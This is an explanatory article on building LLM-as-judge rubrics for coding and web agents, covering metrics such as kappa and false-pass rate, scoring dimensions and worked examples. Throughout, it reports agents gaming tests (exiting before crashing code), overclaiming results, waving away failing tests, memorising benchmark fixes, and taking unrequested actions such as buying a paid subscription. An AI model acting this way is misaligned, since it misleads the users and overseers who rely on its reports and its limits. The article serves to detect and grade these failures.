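# Designing LLM-as-judge rubrics for evaluating software and web agents

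## What a judge rubric is and when an agent needs one

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM) grades the work of another AI system. A rubric is the written set of criteria, with scales and weights, that the grading model applies. Developers and researchers use this method when the work is too varied for a fixed test and there is too much of it for people to read, as is often the case with AI agents.

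An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. A software agent works in a code repository, where it opens and edits files, runs commands and reads the results. A web agent works in a browser, where it clicks, types and scrolls. A run may take a few steps or several hundred. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including observations, actions, tool results and messages. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. The artifact is what the run leaves behind, which may be a patch (a set of changes to code), an application, a file or a changed page. The artifact may not match what the agent reports in the trajectory. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent's last message says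 a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The judge is the language model, with or without tools, that grades the trajectory or the artifact. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies on judging software, defines the judge as a function. Its inputs are the type of evaluation (grading one item, comparing two, or ranking several), the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference such as a known correct solution. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), the rubric is usually in the prompt, along with a numerical scale or a yes/no verdict.

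A criterion is a requirement in a rubric that is graded separately, and an anchor is the description of what earns a given grade on it. *MyPCBench* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that operate a personal computer, is a typical example. Its rubrics have 3 to 13 criteria per task, with an average of 6.5. The judge runs once for each criterion and receives the task, that criterion, every action and every screenshot. The task's score is the weighted share of criteria that pass, and a stricter figure counts only the tasks on which every criterion passes. Criteria are graded separately because a single overall score can easily hide a critical error in a long run, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) argues.

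A rubric can produce an outcome score, which measures whether the user's goal was achieved, and a process score, which measures how well the agent acted given what it could control. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the product to the cart. The agent earns full process credit, but the outcome is still a failure. Some rubrics grade only the process. One in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) rates a coding trajectory from 1 to 5 on planning, grounding (whether the agent's claims rest on what it has observed), reflection after a failed action, and efficiency, then averages the four ratings.

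LLM judges were first used to evaluate chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also found biases in the judges, which often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Two of the three models tested wrongly preferred answers padded with a reworded copy of their own list in 91.3% of cases. A judge can read a whole chat answer, but coding agents produce projects of many files, so *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave the judge tools to locate and read them. This judge graded three coding agents on 55 tasks with 365 requirements. For one of the agents, OpenHands, its verdicts matched the human consensus on 90% of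 requirements, against 60% for a judge without the tools. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) compared judges' verdicts on web agents with expert reviews of 1,302 trajectories. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from judges that go by how correct an answer looks to judges that run code, query systems and look for evidence.

### Three kinds of grader

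A deterministic check is a test or script that returns the same verdict on the same input without a model's judgment. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, grades a patch by running the project's tests. The patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, compares the final database state with a known goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required confirmation (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Counsel*). These checks are fast and cheap to run, but each task needs its own, which makes them expensive to write. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives this expense as the reason tests of phone agents increasingly rely on model judges.

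Scripts can also be consistently wrong, either rejecting good work or accepting bad work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of research-reproduction tasks, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the ambiguous tasks and gave it a less restrictive set-up. Lù and Kazemnejad found that the rules in common web benchmarks also tend to undercount successes. Other scripts accept bad work because they inspect the wrong thing. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written scripts, one per task, with a judge working from recorded observations. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the scripts passed 25.9% of the failed runs and the judge passed 27.9%. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the scripts passed 16.9% and the judge 15.4%. The correct labels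 came from the benchmarks' official evaluators, which are also scripts, so these error rates apply to automatically generated scripts, not to scripts in general.

A model judge costs from a few cents to a few dollars per run. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* puts the price of grading 38,382 coding trajectories with GPT-4o, an older model, at about $2,750, or roughly seven cents each. *MAADBench* (2026) cites an average of $1.80 per trajectory, with a range from $0.37 to $4.14, for labelling failures with OpenAI's o1. Judges characteristically err by accepting the agent's own account of its work, which is part of the trajectory. A judge that rewards a fluent account will pass a failed run, a mistake that *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls over-crediting. Missing evidence causes similar errors. As Sun and colleagues point out, a screenshot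 of edited text is evidence of what was on the screen, but only reading the file shows whether the agent saved the edit. Unlike a script, a judge may also grade the same run differently on a second pass.

Evaluators measure the other two against human annotators, who are slow. A SWE-bench trajectory takes about two hours to annotate, according to Pisupati and colleagues. *MAADBench* reports a similar total, with 35 minutes for the first annotator and 20 minutes for each of four checking rounds. Finer labels take far longer. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled every step of 305 desktop runs, which took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in all. A model judge could label the whole set for an estimated $9.53 to $249.60, depending on the model and how long it reasoned.

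The cheaper labels were not as good. On a 100-point scale of agreement with the human labels, the most expensive judge scored 94.3 for spotting when the agent had completed a subgoal, close to a second person's 97.6. It scored 61.9 for recognising whether a subgoal was possible, compared with the person's 91.6. A judge can be nearly as good as a person on one criterion and much worse on another in the same rubric and on the same runs.

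Human graders disagree too. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, pairs of experts differed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements before they discussed their verdicts. For one agent, one expert disagreed with the eventual consensus on 23.77% of the requirements, while a majority vote of the three experts disagreed with it on 6.01%. The usual standard for comparison is therefore a human reference label, meaning the verdict that people settled on, rather than one grader's first opinion.

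Anthropic recommends deterministic graders where possible, model graders where necessary or where flexibility helps, and human graders sparingly, for validation. Starting with deterministic graders is sound because the judge cannot get a criterion wrong if a script settles it. It is hard to know when a script does, because no acceptable run can fail it and no unacceptable run can pass it. Many scripts meet only one of these conditions. For example, a patch that breaks previously passing tests probably has something wrong with it, but a patch that passes every test may still be one that a maintainer would refuse. A sensible design uses scripts for the criteria they can settle and leaves the rest to the judge. Anthropic describes this as the common arrangement for coding agents, with unit tests for correctness and a rubric for code quality.

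An agent needs a judge rubric when scripts can't check everything that matters and there are too many runs for people to grade. Reading forty runs at half an hour each takes 20 hours, whereas the expert who designed Rosset and colleagues' judge needed three weeks and 32 experiments.

### Two invented tasks

The first task, an invented one for a software agent, is to "make the date parser accept ISO week dates such as 2026-W49-6, and add tests". An ISO week date gives a year, a week and a day of the week, so 2026-W49-6 is Saturday 5 December 2026.

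A script can check much of this. It can confirm that the parser turns 2026-W49-6 into the right date and still handles the formats it accepted before. It can test dates around New Year, when the week's year and the calendar year can differ, such as 2026-W01-1, which is 29 December 2025, and 2026-W53-5, which is 1 January 2027. It can confirm that the parser rejects 2026-W54-1, since no year has 54 weeks. It can also partly check the agent's own tests by running them on the old code, where at least one should fail.

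It can't check whether the new tests cover cases that could plausibly go wrong or just repeat the example from the request in five variants. Nor can it check whether the change fits the way the parser already handles other formats or adds a second parser to the first. If the agent says in its closing message that the full test suite passed, it can't check whether the agent ran the full suite. The request is also vague about the ISO standard's compact form, 2026W496, which "ISO week dates such as" may or may not include. Someone has to decide whether it does before any human or automated grader can judge that part of the change.

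The second task, also invented, is for a web agent: "put 1 kg of organic rice in the cart, or ordinary rice if organic is out of stock, and do not check out". If the shop is a test site whose database the evaluator can read, a script can verify that the cart holds 1 kg of rice and nothing else, and that no order exists. With a record of the stock at the time of the run, it can also verify that the agent chose the right kind. On a live shop, the evaluator has no access to the database, and the stock may have changed an hour later. The screenshots and the list of actions are the only evidence, so the judge has to assess nearly every criterion.

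Parts of this errand need judgment on either site. Two 500 g bags probably count as 1 kg, and a 1 kg bag of rice mixed with lentils probably does not count as rice. An agent that puts ordinary rice in the cart after one misspelled search for the organic kind has skipped a step, even if organic rice was out of stock. If the shop has no rice of either kind, an agent that searches properly, reports this and leaves the cart empty deserves a high process score and a failing outcome score. Rosset and colleagues, who use a similar example with blueberries, mark criteria that depend on a clause like "or, if unavailable" as conditional and leave them out of the total when the condition does not arise.

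### Measuring how well a judge agrees with people

The evaluator needs to measure how well the judge handles such questions. To do this, the evaluator collects human reference labels for a sample of runs, has the judge grade the same runs, and counts the four combinations of label and verdict. A false pass is a run that the judge accepts but that is labeled a failure in the human reference; a false fail is the reverse. The following counts, for 200 runs, are invented.

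| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | a = 108 | b = 16 (false passes) | 124 |
| Judge: fail | c = 12 (false fails) | d = 64 | 76 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Most of the measures in the literature are ratios of these cells.

| Measure | What it is | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all runs on which judge and people agree | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) = 172 / 200 | 0.86 |
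| Precision | share of the judge's passes that people also passed | a / (a + b) = 108 / 124 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of the truly good runs that the judge passed | a / (a + c) = 108 / 120 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | share of the truly bad runs that the judge failed | d / (b + d) = 64 / 80 | 0.80 |
| False-pass rate | share of the truly bad runs that the judge passed | b / (b + d) = 16 / 80 | 0.20 |
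| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 | 0.85 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2a / (2a + b + c) = 216 / 244 | 0.89 |

Cohen's kappa takes one more step, because two graders will agree on some runs by luck. In the table the judge passes 62% of the runs and people pass 60%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would be "pass" on 0.62 × 0.60 = 0.372 of the runs and both "fail" on 0.38 × 0.40 = 0.152. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 0.524. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

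κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.336 / 0.476 = 0.71

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Agreement for the expert-designed judge of Rosset and colleagues rose from near 0 to about 0.7 during development.

The false-pass rate is easy to confuse with the share of the judge's passes that are wrong. The false-pass rate, 0.20, is the share of bad runs that the judge passes, and it depends mainly on the judge. The share of passes that are wrong is 16 / 124, or 0.13, and it depends heavily on the agent. Suppose the same judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, grades 200 runs by a much weaker agent, and people pass only 20 of them. The judge now makes 18 correct passes and 36 false ones. Precision drops from 0.87 to 0.33 and kappa from 0.71 to 0.40, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. Accuracy falls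 only to 0.81, even though two in three passes are now wrong.

Plain accuracy can also overstate how good a judge is on real data. MetaGPT, one of the agents Zhuge and colleagues tested, met only 22.13% of the requirements by human consensus. A judge that always answered "not met" would therefore have agreed with people on about 78% of the requirements. The judge without tools agreed on 84.15%, only about 6 percentage points more.

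F1 also has a weakness, because its formula leaves out d, the number of correctly failed runs. Some studies therefore report macro-F1, the mean of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails. In the invented table, macro-F1 is (0.89 + 0.82) / 2, or 0.85. The 100-point scale in *OSWorld-Pro* is a macro-F1.

Published figures also depend on what a study counts as a "positive". Wang, Gu and colleagues count a successful run as positive, so their false positive is a false pass. In *Counsel*, the judges flag errors, so a wrong flag is closer to a false fail. If a judge can abstain, its accuracy also depends on how abstentions are counted. Sun and colleagues' judge decided 82% of the AndroidWorld runs and was right on 95.1% of those, but its accuracy was 90.5% when every abstention counted as a fail.

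## Choosing what to score in a software agent's work

A software agent's patch can pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain, and an agent can describe good work inaccurately. An evaluator can therefore choose to score correctness, fit to the request, scope of the edits, quality of the tests, efficiency, maintainability, security and honest reporting. Each dimension costs money to grade and gives the judge another chance to be wrong, so it helps to know first how much a test suite alone would miss.

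### What a passing test suite misses

Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. The main evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), where a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled all the merge rates to that baseline. Even then, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches.

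Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem at all. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, but the agents were at a disadvantage because they could not revise a patch after feedback. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

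An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two open-source repositories. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, but when METR reviewed some of its patches by hand, none was ready to merge because of problems with test coverage, formatting and general code quality.

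Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. Some tests required an implementation detail that the task never mentioned. For example, one imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed. Other tests checked behaviour that the description left out. Because the audit selected hard tasks, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks.

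OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly from a short piece of the task description. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, puts the leading score on SWE-bench Verified at 97% in September 2026. A system with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it passes at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Memory of the original fixes is a likely explanation.

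OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers named most often was a test suite that covers too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. A parallel review by AI agents put that figure at 4.1%.

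Before building a rubric around a test suite, an evaluator should check that the suite accepts correct solutions written in different ways and rejects half-finished ones.

### Correctness, fit to the request and scope

Correctness means that the code gives the right result on every input that matters, and tests measure it best. A judge can also look for code that passes the tests in the wrong way, which the tests themselves cannot detect. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which one model proposes several actions at each turn and a second model picks one. To see whether this selection encouraged cheating, they had a judge with tools inspect 2,300 runs that had passed their tests, and it flagged only 17. In three of these, the agent made a program exit before it reached the code that crashed, and the tests still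 passed.

Fit to the request is whether the agent solved the user's problem within the limits the user set. In one of Bhandari and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to split a dataset so that no directory held more than 30 files or folders. In three of four runs, the unassisted agent put 330 items in one directory because it had checked only that each item held no more than 30 files. A script written in advance can enforce a limit like this. A judge can look for the code that meets each requirement in the request, which also works for instructions that are hard to script, such as "ask me before you change the schema".

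Scope is whether the edits stay within what the task needs. Version control lists every changed file, so a script can fail a run that changes a forbidden file. The project's existing tests also catch some of the damage from stray edits. A fixed list of permitted files is too strict when good solutions can change different files. The rubric can instead have the judge check whether the task required each file to be changed.

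Evaluators disagree about how to score unrequested features. Bhandari and colleagues count added functionality as a fault. *Trace2Eval*, a benchmark of real users' coding requests, gives a few points for useful additions such as search or filtering. Both choices are reasonable for their tasks. Someone who asks for "an expense tracker" may welcome a search box, but a maintainer who asks for ISO week dates has to review and support any other date format that the agent adds. Rubric writers therefore have to specify whether additions earn or lose points.

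### The tests that an agent writes

If the request asks for tests, they need a grade separate from the code's. Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage means faults could go unnoticed, because tests cannot catch a fault in a line they never run. Even with high coverage, the tests may not check that the results are correct.

Suppose the agent's date parser handles week dates in a few lines without branches, and these lines wrongly count weeks from 1 January. The ISO standard counts them from the Monday of week 1, which for 2026 is 29 December 2025, so the parser turns 2026-W49-6 into 8 December instead of 5 December. Each of the three tests in the table below runs every new line and passes.

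Mutation testing is a stronger check. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and reruns the tests after each one. The mutation score is the share of these changes that cause a test to fail. It doesn't measure whether the tests' expected answers are right.

| Test of the faulty parser | Line coverage | Mutation score | Judge criterion that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
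| 2026-W49-6 gives some date | Full | Low, since most wrong results are still dates | The test checks the format and not the value |
| 2026-W49-6 gives 8 December 2026, copied from the parser's output | Full | High | The expected value comes from the code and not from the task |
| 2024-W10-3 gives 6 March 2024, which is correct | Full | High | The input is one on which wrong code also passes |

The third test misses the fault because 2024 began on a Monday, so counting from 1 January gives the right date. The second test expects a value copied from the parser's faulty output, so it will fail if anyone later corrects the parser. Even if the parser had been right, the test would not have been an independent check. The finished test file looks the same whether the agent worked out the date or pasted it in, so a judge needs the trajectory to apply this criterion reliably.

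An evaluator can also write the faulty parser in advance and check whether the agent's tests reject it. This exposes all three tests, but it works only for mistakes the evaluator has foreseen, and only if the agent's tests can call the substitute parser.

The three judge criteria come from a list of 28 yes/no questions that Bhandari and colleagues used to grade trajectories. Another criterion flags tests that pass even if the code is wrong, for instance because they check only that the program raised no error. An agent's own check can mislead. In one of their runs, the task specified a report with entries labelled `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`, but the agent labelled them `a`, `b` and `c`. It then checked the report against its own labels and printed that all checks had passed, but the official test failed.

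### Efficiency of the code and of the run

"Efficiency" can mean the speed and memory use of the delivered code, or the steps, tokens and time the agent used. A short run can produce slow code, so the two need separate scores.

The code's efficiency is best measured with a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time and memory, or with a timed comparison against a reference solution. Timings alone can mislead. In Kadam's experiments, about half of the techniques for faster code improved the running time without reducing the number of instructions executed. Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that maintainability and security improved with general capability but efficiency did not, so a stronger model won't necessarily write faster code. A judge is useful for explaining how the amount of computation grows with the size of the input, and for assessing whether speed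 matters for the task. An extra microsecond is unnoticeable in a settings page, but it can add up in a date parser, which may run on millions of log lines.

The run's log already records turns and tokens, so no judge is needed to count them. The evaluator still has to decide which to report, because they can move in opposite directions. In the study by Bhandari and colleagues, the model K2-Horizon averaged 69.5 turns per attempt and produced about 72,000 tokens. When a second model chose among eight proposed actions at every turn, the average fell by about half, to 33.9 turns, but the two models together produced about 403,000 tokens, more than five times as many.

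An LLM judge can assess whether an agent's steps were useful. In one task, unassisted agents reread the same source file between 47 and 112 times and failed. A script can count the rereads, but the count doesn't show whether they were useful, since some rereading is sensible in a long debugging session. "Did the agent repeat a failed command without changing anything relevant?" is a better question for a judge than "Was the agent efficient?" because the trajectory contains the answer.

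### Maintainability, security and honest reporting

Maintainability is how easily another developer can read and change the code. Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, count style violations, duplicated passages and overly complex functions. These counts are easy to collect and repeatable, but they are a poor target. When Kadam had models revise their code using an analyser's warnings, the number of warnings fell, but a judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. The judge's ratings are also imperfect, and Kadam notes that a preference for longer answers can distort them.

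A judge can contribute by comparing the agent's code with the surrounding project, for example by checking whether the agent added a date parser to a project that already had one. Such questions are safer than asking the judge to rate readability, on which *Trace2Eval*'s judge agreed with people no better than chance.

Security needs its own score because working code is often unsafe. Kadam found that frontier agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories. Kadam's review also cites BaxBench, where attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs. Running an attack against the finished program is the most direct test. A static scanner is easier to run, but code can also pass it more easily without being secure. The techniques in Kadam's comparison reduced scanner warnings far more often than they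 raised the share of code that was both working and secure. A judge can read the change for risks that depend on context, such as a new function that skips the permission check its neighbours perform.

To score honest reporting, the judge checks each claim in the agent's closing message against the log of commands and their output. In one of Bhandari and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for the repository's tests to pass. An agent saw one of them fail, called it "unrelated" to the fix, and submitted the work. Scoring honest reporting separately is useful even when the code is good, because a user who reads that every test passed may not run them again.

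### How three evaluation systems divide these dimensions

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents. To choose scoring dimensions, they read the reasons people gave for preferring one output to another. Requested functionality appeared in 58.5% of the reasons, whether the program ran in 33.8%, and robustness in 26.2%. Experts then settled on 11 dimensions in three groups and set the weights by their own judgment of what users care about rather than by these frequencies. The judge grades each dimension 0, 1 or 2.

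| Group | Dimension | Weight | Evidence | What the judge examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 50% | Requirement implementation | 22.5% | Source code | Where the code meets each core requirement |
| | Code execution | 20% | Running program | Start-up, responses and output |
| | Data authenticity | 7.5% | Running program | Whether displayed results come from real inputs and computation |
| Code quality, 35% | Robustness | 10% | Source code | Input checks and what happens after an error |
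| | Readability | 7.5% | Source code | Names, structure and flow, as a new developer would meet them |
| | Architecture and technical choice | 7.5% | Source code | Modules, dependencies and flow of data |
| | Time and space complexity | 5% | Source code | How time and memory grow with the workload |
| | Repair cost | 5% | Source code | How much code someone must change to fix the remaining defects |
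| User experience, 15% | Interface and interaction | 7.5% | Rendered screens and use | Layout, feedback and whether core operations finish |
| | Information presentation | 5% | Rendered screens | Grouping, legibility and fit to the display |
| | Feature richness | 2.5% | Source code | Useful working additions beyond the request |

The evidence column prevents some easy mistakes. One finance application in the study had polished pages, but its summaries were fixed text that the expense form did not update. A judge that graded only screenshots would probably have scored it highly. Another application had a working back end but only a placeholder for the user's pages, and a judge reading back-end code could overlook that. The instructions also prohibit penalising one defect under several dimensions, which is a risk when a program that fails to start also has no usable interface.

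*Trace2Eval* grades only the artifact. It has no dimension for the agent's tests, the scope of its edits, security or honest reporting. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, grade the whole session instead, including the agent's conversation with a simulated user. Their judges score five dimensions:

- end result: whether the outcome is complete and fit for purpose;
- instruction compliance: whether the agent followed explicit rules and the requested order of steps, however good the outcome;
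- pitfalls: loops, missing validation, stopping too early and similar failures;
- pleasantness: whether the agent was clear, accurate and helpful to work with;
- tool calls: whether the agent chose suitable tools, used them correctly and recovered from errors.

Scripts compute a sixth score, the share of scenarios that pass every formal check, such as tests, permitted file changes or static analysis. *AgentLens* also records cost, latency, token throughput, the number of tool calls and each tool's success rate. The total is the plain average of the six scores and excludes these efficiency figures.

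Bhandari and colleagues use 28 narrower criteria. They took 13 from an earlier study of coding agents and wrote 15 themselves, each as a fault that the judge flags only if it finds specific evidence. The table groups all 28 by dimension. The percentages are the shares of runs flagged for two unassisted agents, first K2-Horizon and then the smaller Qwen3.6.

| Dimension | Faults the judge looks for |
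|---|---|
| Fit to the request | Ignored instructions (17%, 36%); incomplete implementation (14%, 53%); deliverables not checked against the task (10%, 26%); misunderstood the goal (0%, 14%); acted on unclear requirements (4%, 1%) |
| Scope and care in editing | File management errors (13%, 14%); overwrote data without checking (6%, 11%); broke existing behaviour (3%, 8%); risky actions without approval (3%, 10%); added unrequested functionality (1%, 1%) |
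| Quality of tests | Left requirements untested (21%, 68%); tests that cannot fail (18%, 58%); checked format, not values (14%, 36%); expected values from the code (12%, 10%); insufficient testing (11%, 49%); trivial inputs (4%, 7%) |
| Conduct of the run | Improper tool use (26%, 32%); looping (24%, 42%); retried without diagnosis (17%, 44%); insufficient debugging (13%, 44%); let one operation's changes affect the next (12%, 19%); blamed the wrong cause for a failure (6%, 18%); skipped relevant code or documents (3%, 26%); lost completed work (0%, 7%) |
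| Honest reporting | Overclaimed results (28%, 69%); ignored a check that contradicted a passing one (18%, 46%); mixed passed, failed and untested items together (8%, 12%) |
| Other | Other agent failure (22%, 28%) |

These rates come from 36 tasks chosen because K2-Horizon had failed each of them at least once, so they overstate how common the faults are in ordinary work. As a check on the judge, the study reports that it flagged fewer problems in correct runs than in incorrect ones, which is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels. The list is still useful to copy from, because most of the questions are specific enough to answer from a log. None covers the code's readability, speed or security, so an evaluator who cares about those needs criteria from elsewhere.

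### What a total hides

In a weighted total, strengths can offset a fatal weakness. Under *Trace2Eval*'s weights, a program that got 0 for code execution and full marks on the other ten dimensions would score 80 out of 100. In practice, a program that does not run would lose marks elsewhere too, but a reader who saw only the total could not tell it from a working program with many small flaws.

Real totals hide differences of this kind. In Podivilov and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.2 in the company's own agent software and 70.1 in Claude Code. In the company's software, it scored 83 for tool use and 66 for the end result, and passed 81.2% of the formal checks. In Claude Code, it scored 58 for tool use and 80 for the end result, and passed 90.6%. On these figures, a team that wants finished work would choose Claude Code, even though the totals are nearly equal. Kimi K2.6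 came last with 28.1. According to the written review of its tool calls, most of the trouble came from a fault in how an outside service parsed them, which is a reason to repair the connection before judging the model.

A single score can also hide progress. METR found that maintainers would merge hardly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the reasons for rejection had changed. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed, and maintainers rejected them only for code quality, which is usually easier to fix.

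The case against using many scores is that they tend to rise and fall together. Across 15 systems, Podivilov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the pitfalls score and the total, and 0.97 between pleasantness and the total. They argue that the dimensions still carry separate information, because the correlations largely disappear when each score is divided by the total. This argument is weak because six scores divided by their average must add up to a constant. If they vary about equally, that alone pushes their average correlation to −0.2, close to the reported average of −0.16.

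An evaluator who only wants to rank systems may therefore need few dimensions. Separate scores are more useful for deciding what to fix, or for checking whether a change that improved one quality has damaged another. Researchers often don't check for such damage. Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed measured any quality beyond the one the researchers were trying to improve.

### Dimensions for the date-parser task

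Each judge question in the date parser table covers something the scripts don't check. The row on fit to the request assumes that the evaluator has already decided whether the request includes the compact form, 2026W496. The rubric can omit user experience because the parser has no interface. Speed probably needs only a check that parsing existing formats has not become slower.

| Dimension | Instrument | Question for the judge |
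|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Tests on ordinary weeks, dates around New Year, invalid weeks and the old formats | Does the code implement the general rule for week dates, or handle only particular examples? |
| Fit to the request | Tests for the agreed reading of the compact form | Can users parse week dates in the same way as the existing formats, without a new option or function? |
| Scope of the edits | List of changed files; existing test suite | Was every changed file necessary for week dates or their tests? |
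| Quality of the tests | Run of the new tests on the old code; line coverage; mutation testing | Did the agent take the expected dates from the standard or the request, and not from the parser's output? |
| Speed of the code | Timed comparison on the existing formats, before and after | Does the change add avoidable work to every call? |
| Efficiency of the run | Steps, tokens, time and cost from the log | Did the agent repeat a failed command without changing anything relevant? |
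| Maintainability | Style checker and complexity tool, before and after | Does the new code follow the way the parser handles its other formats? |
| Security | Static scanner; long malformed strings with a time limit | Does the new code use any part of the input before checking it? |
| Honest reporting | Test commands and their results from the log | Does the log support every claim in the closing message? |

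## Choosing what to score in a web agent's run

A judge can score whether a web agent reached the user's goal, whether it acted sensibly on the way, whether it did anything nobody requested (such as joining a mailing list), and whether it wasted steps. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another in the same run. For example, it can fill the right cart after forty pointless clicks, or do everything right but fail because the site is down. Software agents raise similar questions, but web agents often work on sites that the evaluator does not control, where failure may not be the agent's fault and a wrong click can spend money or send a message.

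### Outcome and process scores

The Universal Verifier, a judge for web agents that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each run two scores. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user who looked at the end result would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. The process score runs from 0 to 1:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

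Applicable criteria are those without a condition and those whose condition came true during the run.

The designers list the causes of failure that lower the process score and those that do not.

| Uncontrollable: no process penalty | Controllable: process penalty |
|---|---|
| Site trouble, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that blocks automated visitors) or a login wall when the agent has no credentials | Choosing the wrong product, place, person or service |
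| The product, business or service no longer exists | Faulty reasoning about the task |
| The item is out of stock, or the date is full | Claiming success without evidence, or inventing information |
| No search result meets every condition | Giving up after one failed attempt |
| | Ignoring available filters or skipping required steps |

An agent stopped by an obstacle earns full process credit only if it reports the obstacle clearly. If it instead uses another source and delivers a correct result, the outcome is a success.

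The rice errand shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for finding out whether organic rice is in stock, 3 for choosing 1 kg of organic rice if it is, 3 for choosing 1 kg of ordinary rice if it isn't, and 3 for putting the chosen rice in the cart. Only one of the two "choosing" criteria can apply, so every run is scored out of 10.

| Run | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
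| Organic rice is in stock, but a login wall blocks the cart. The agent has no account and reports this. | (4 + 3 + 3) / 10 = 1.0 | 0 |
| The same wall blocks the cart, but the agent's closing message says the rice is in it. | (4 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.7 | 0 |
| Organic rice is out of stock, and the agent puts ordinary rice in the cart. | (4 + 3 + 3) / 10 = 1.0 | 1 |
| The agent puts organic rice in the cart and also accepts a paid recipe subscription. The judge adds a 2-point criterion for this and awards nothing on it. | 10 / 12 = 0.83 | 0 |

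The outcome score alone doesn't show that the report in the first run is honest and the one in the second is false, and the process score alone makes the first run look perfect even though the user has no rice.

The choice of score can change a published result substantially. With GPT-5 as the agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier passed 63.5% of runs on process and 39.9% on outcome. The gap between the two rates ranged from 8 to 24 percentage points across three benchmarks and two agents. Obstacles probably do not explain the whole gap. In its comparisons with human labels, the study counts a process score of 0.8 or more as a success, so the run with the recipe subscription passes on process too.

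Process scores are also harder to agree on. When two people independently graded the same web runs, they agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57) and on the process 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45). An evaluator who can report only one score should probably report the outcome, which is also closer to what users care about. The process score is more useful for telling whether the agent or the site needs attention.

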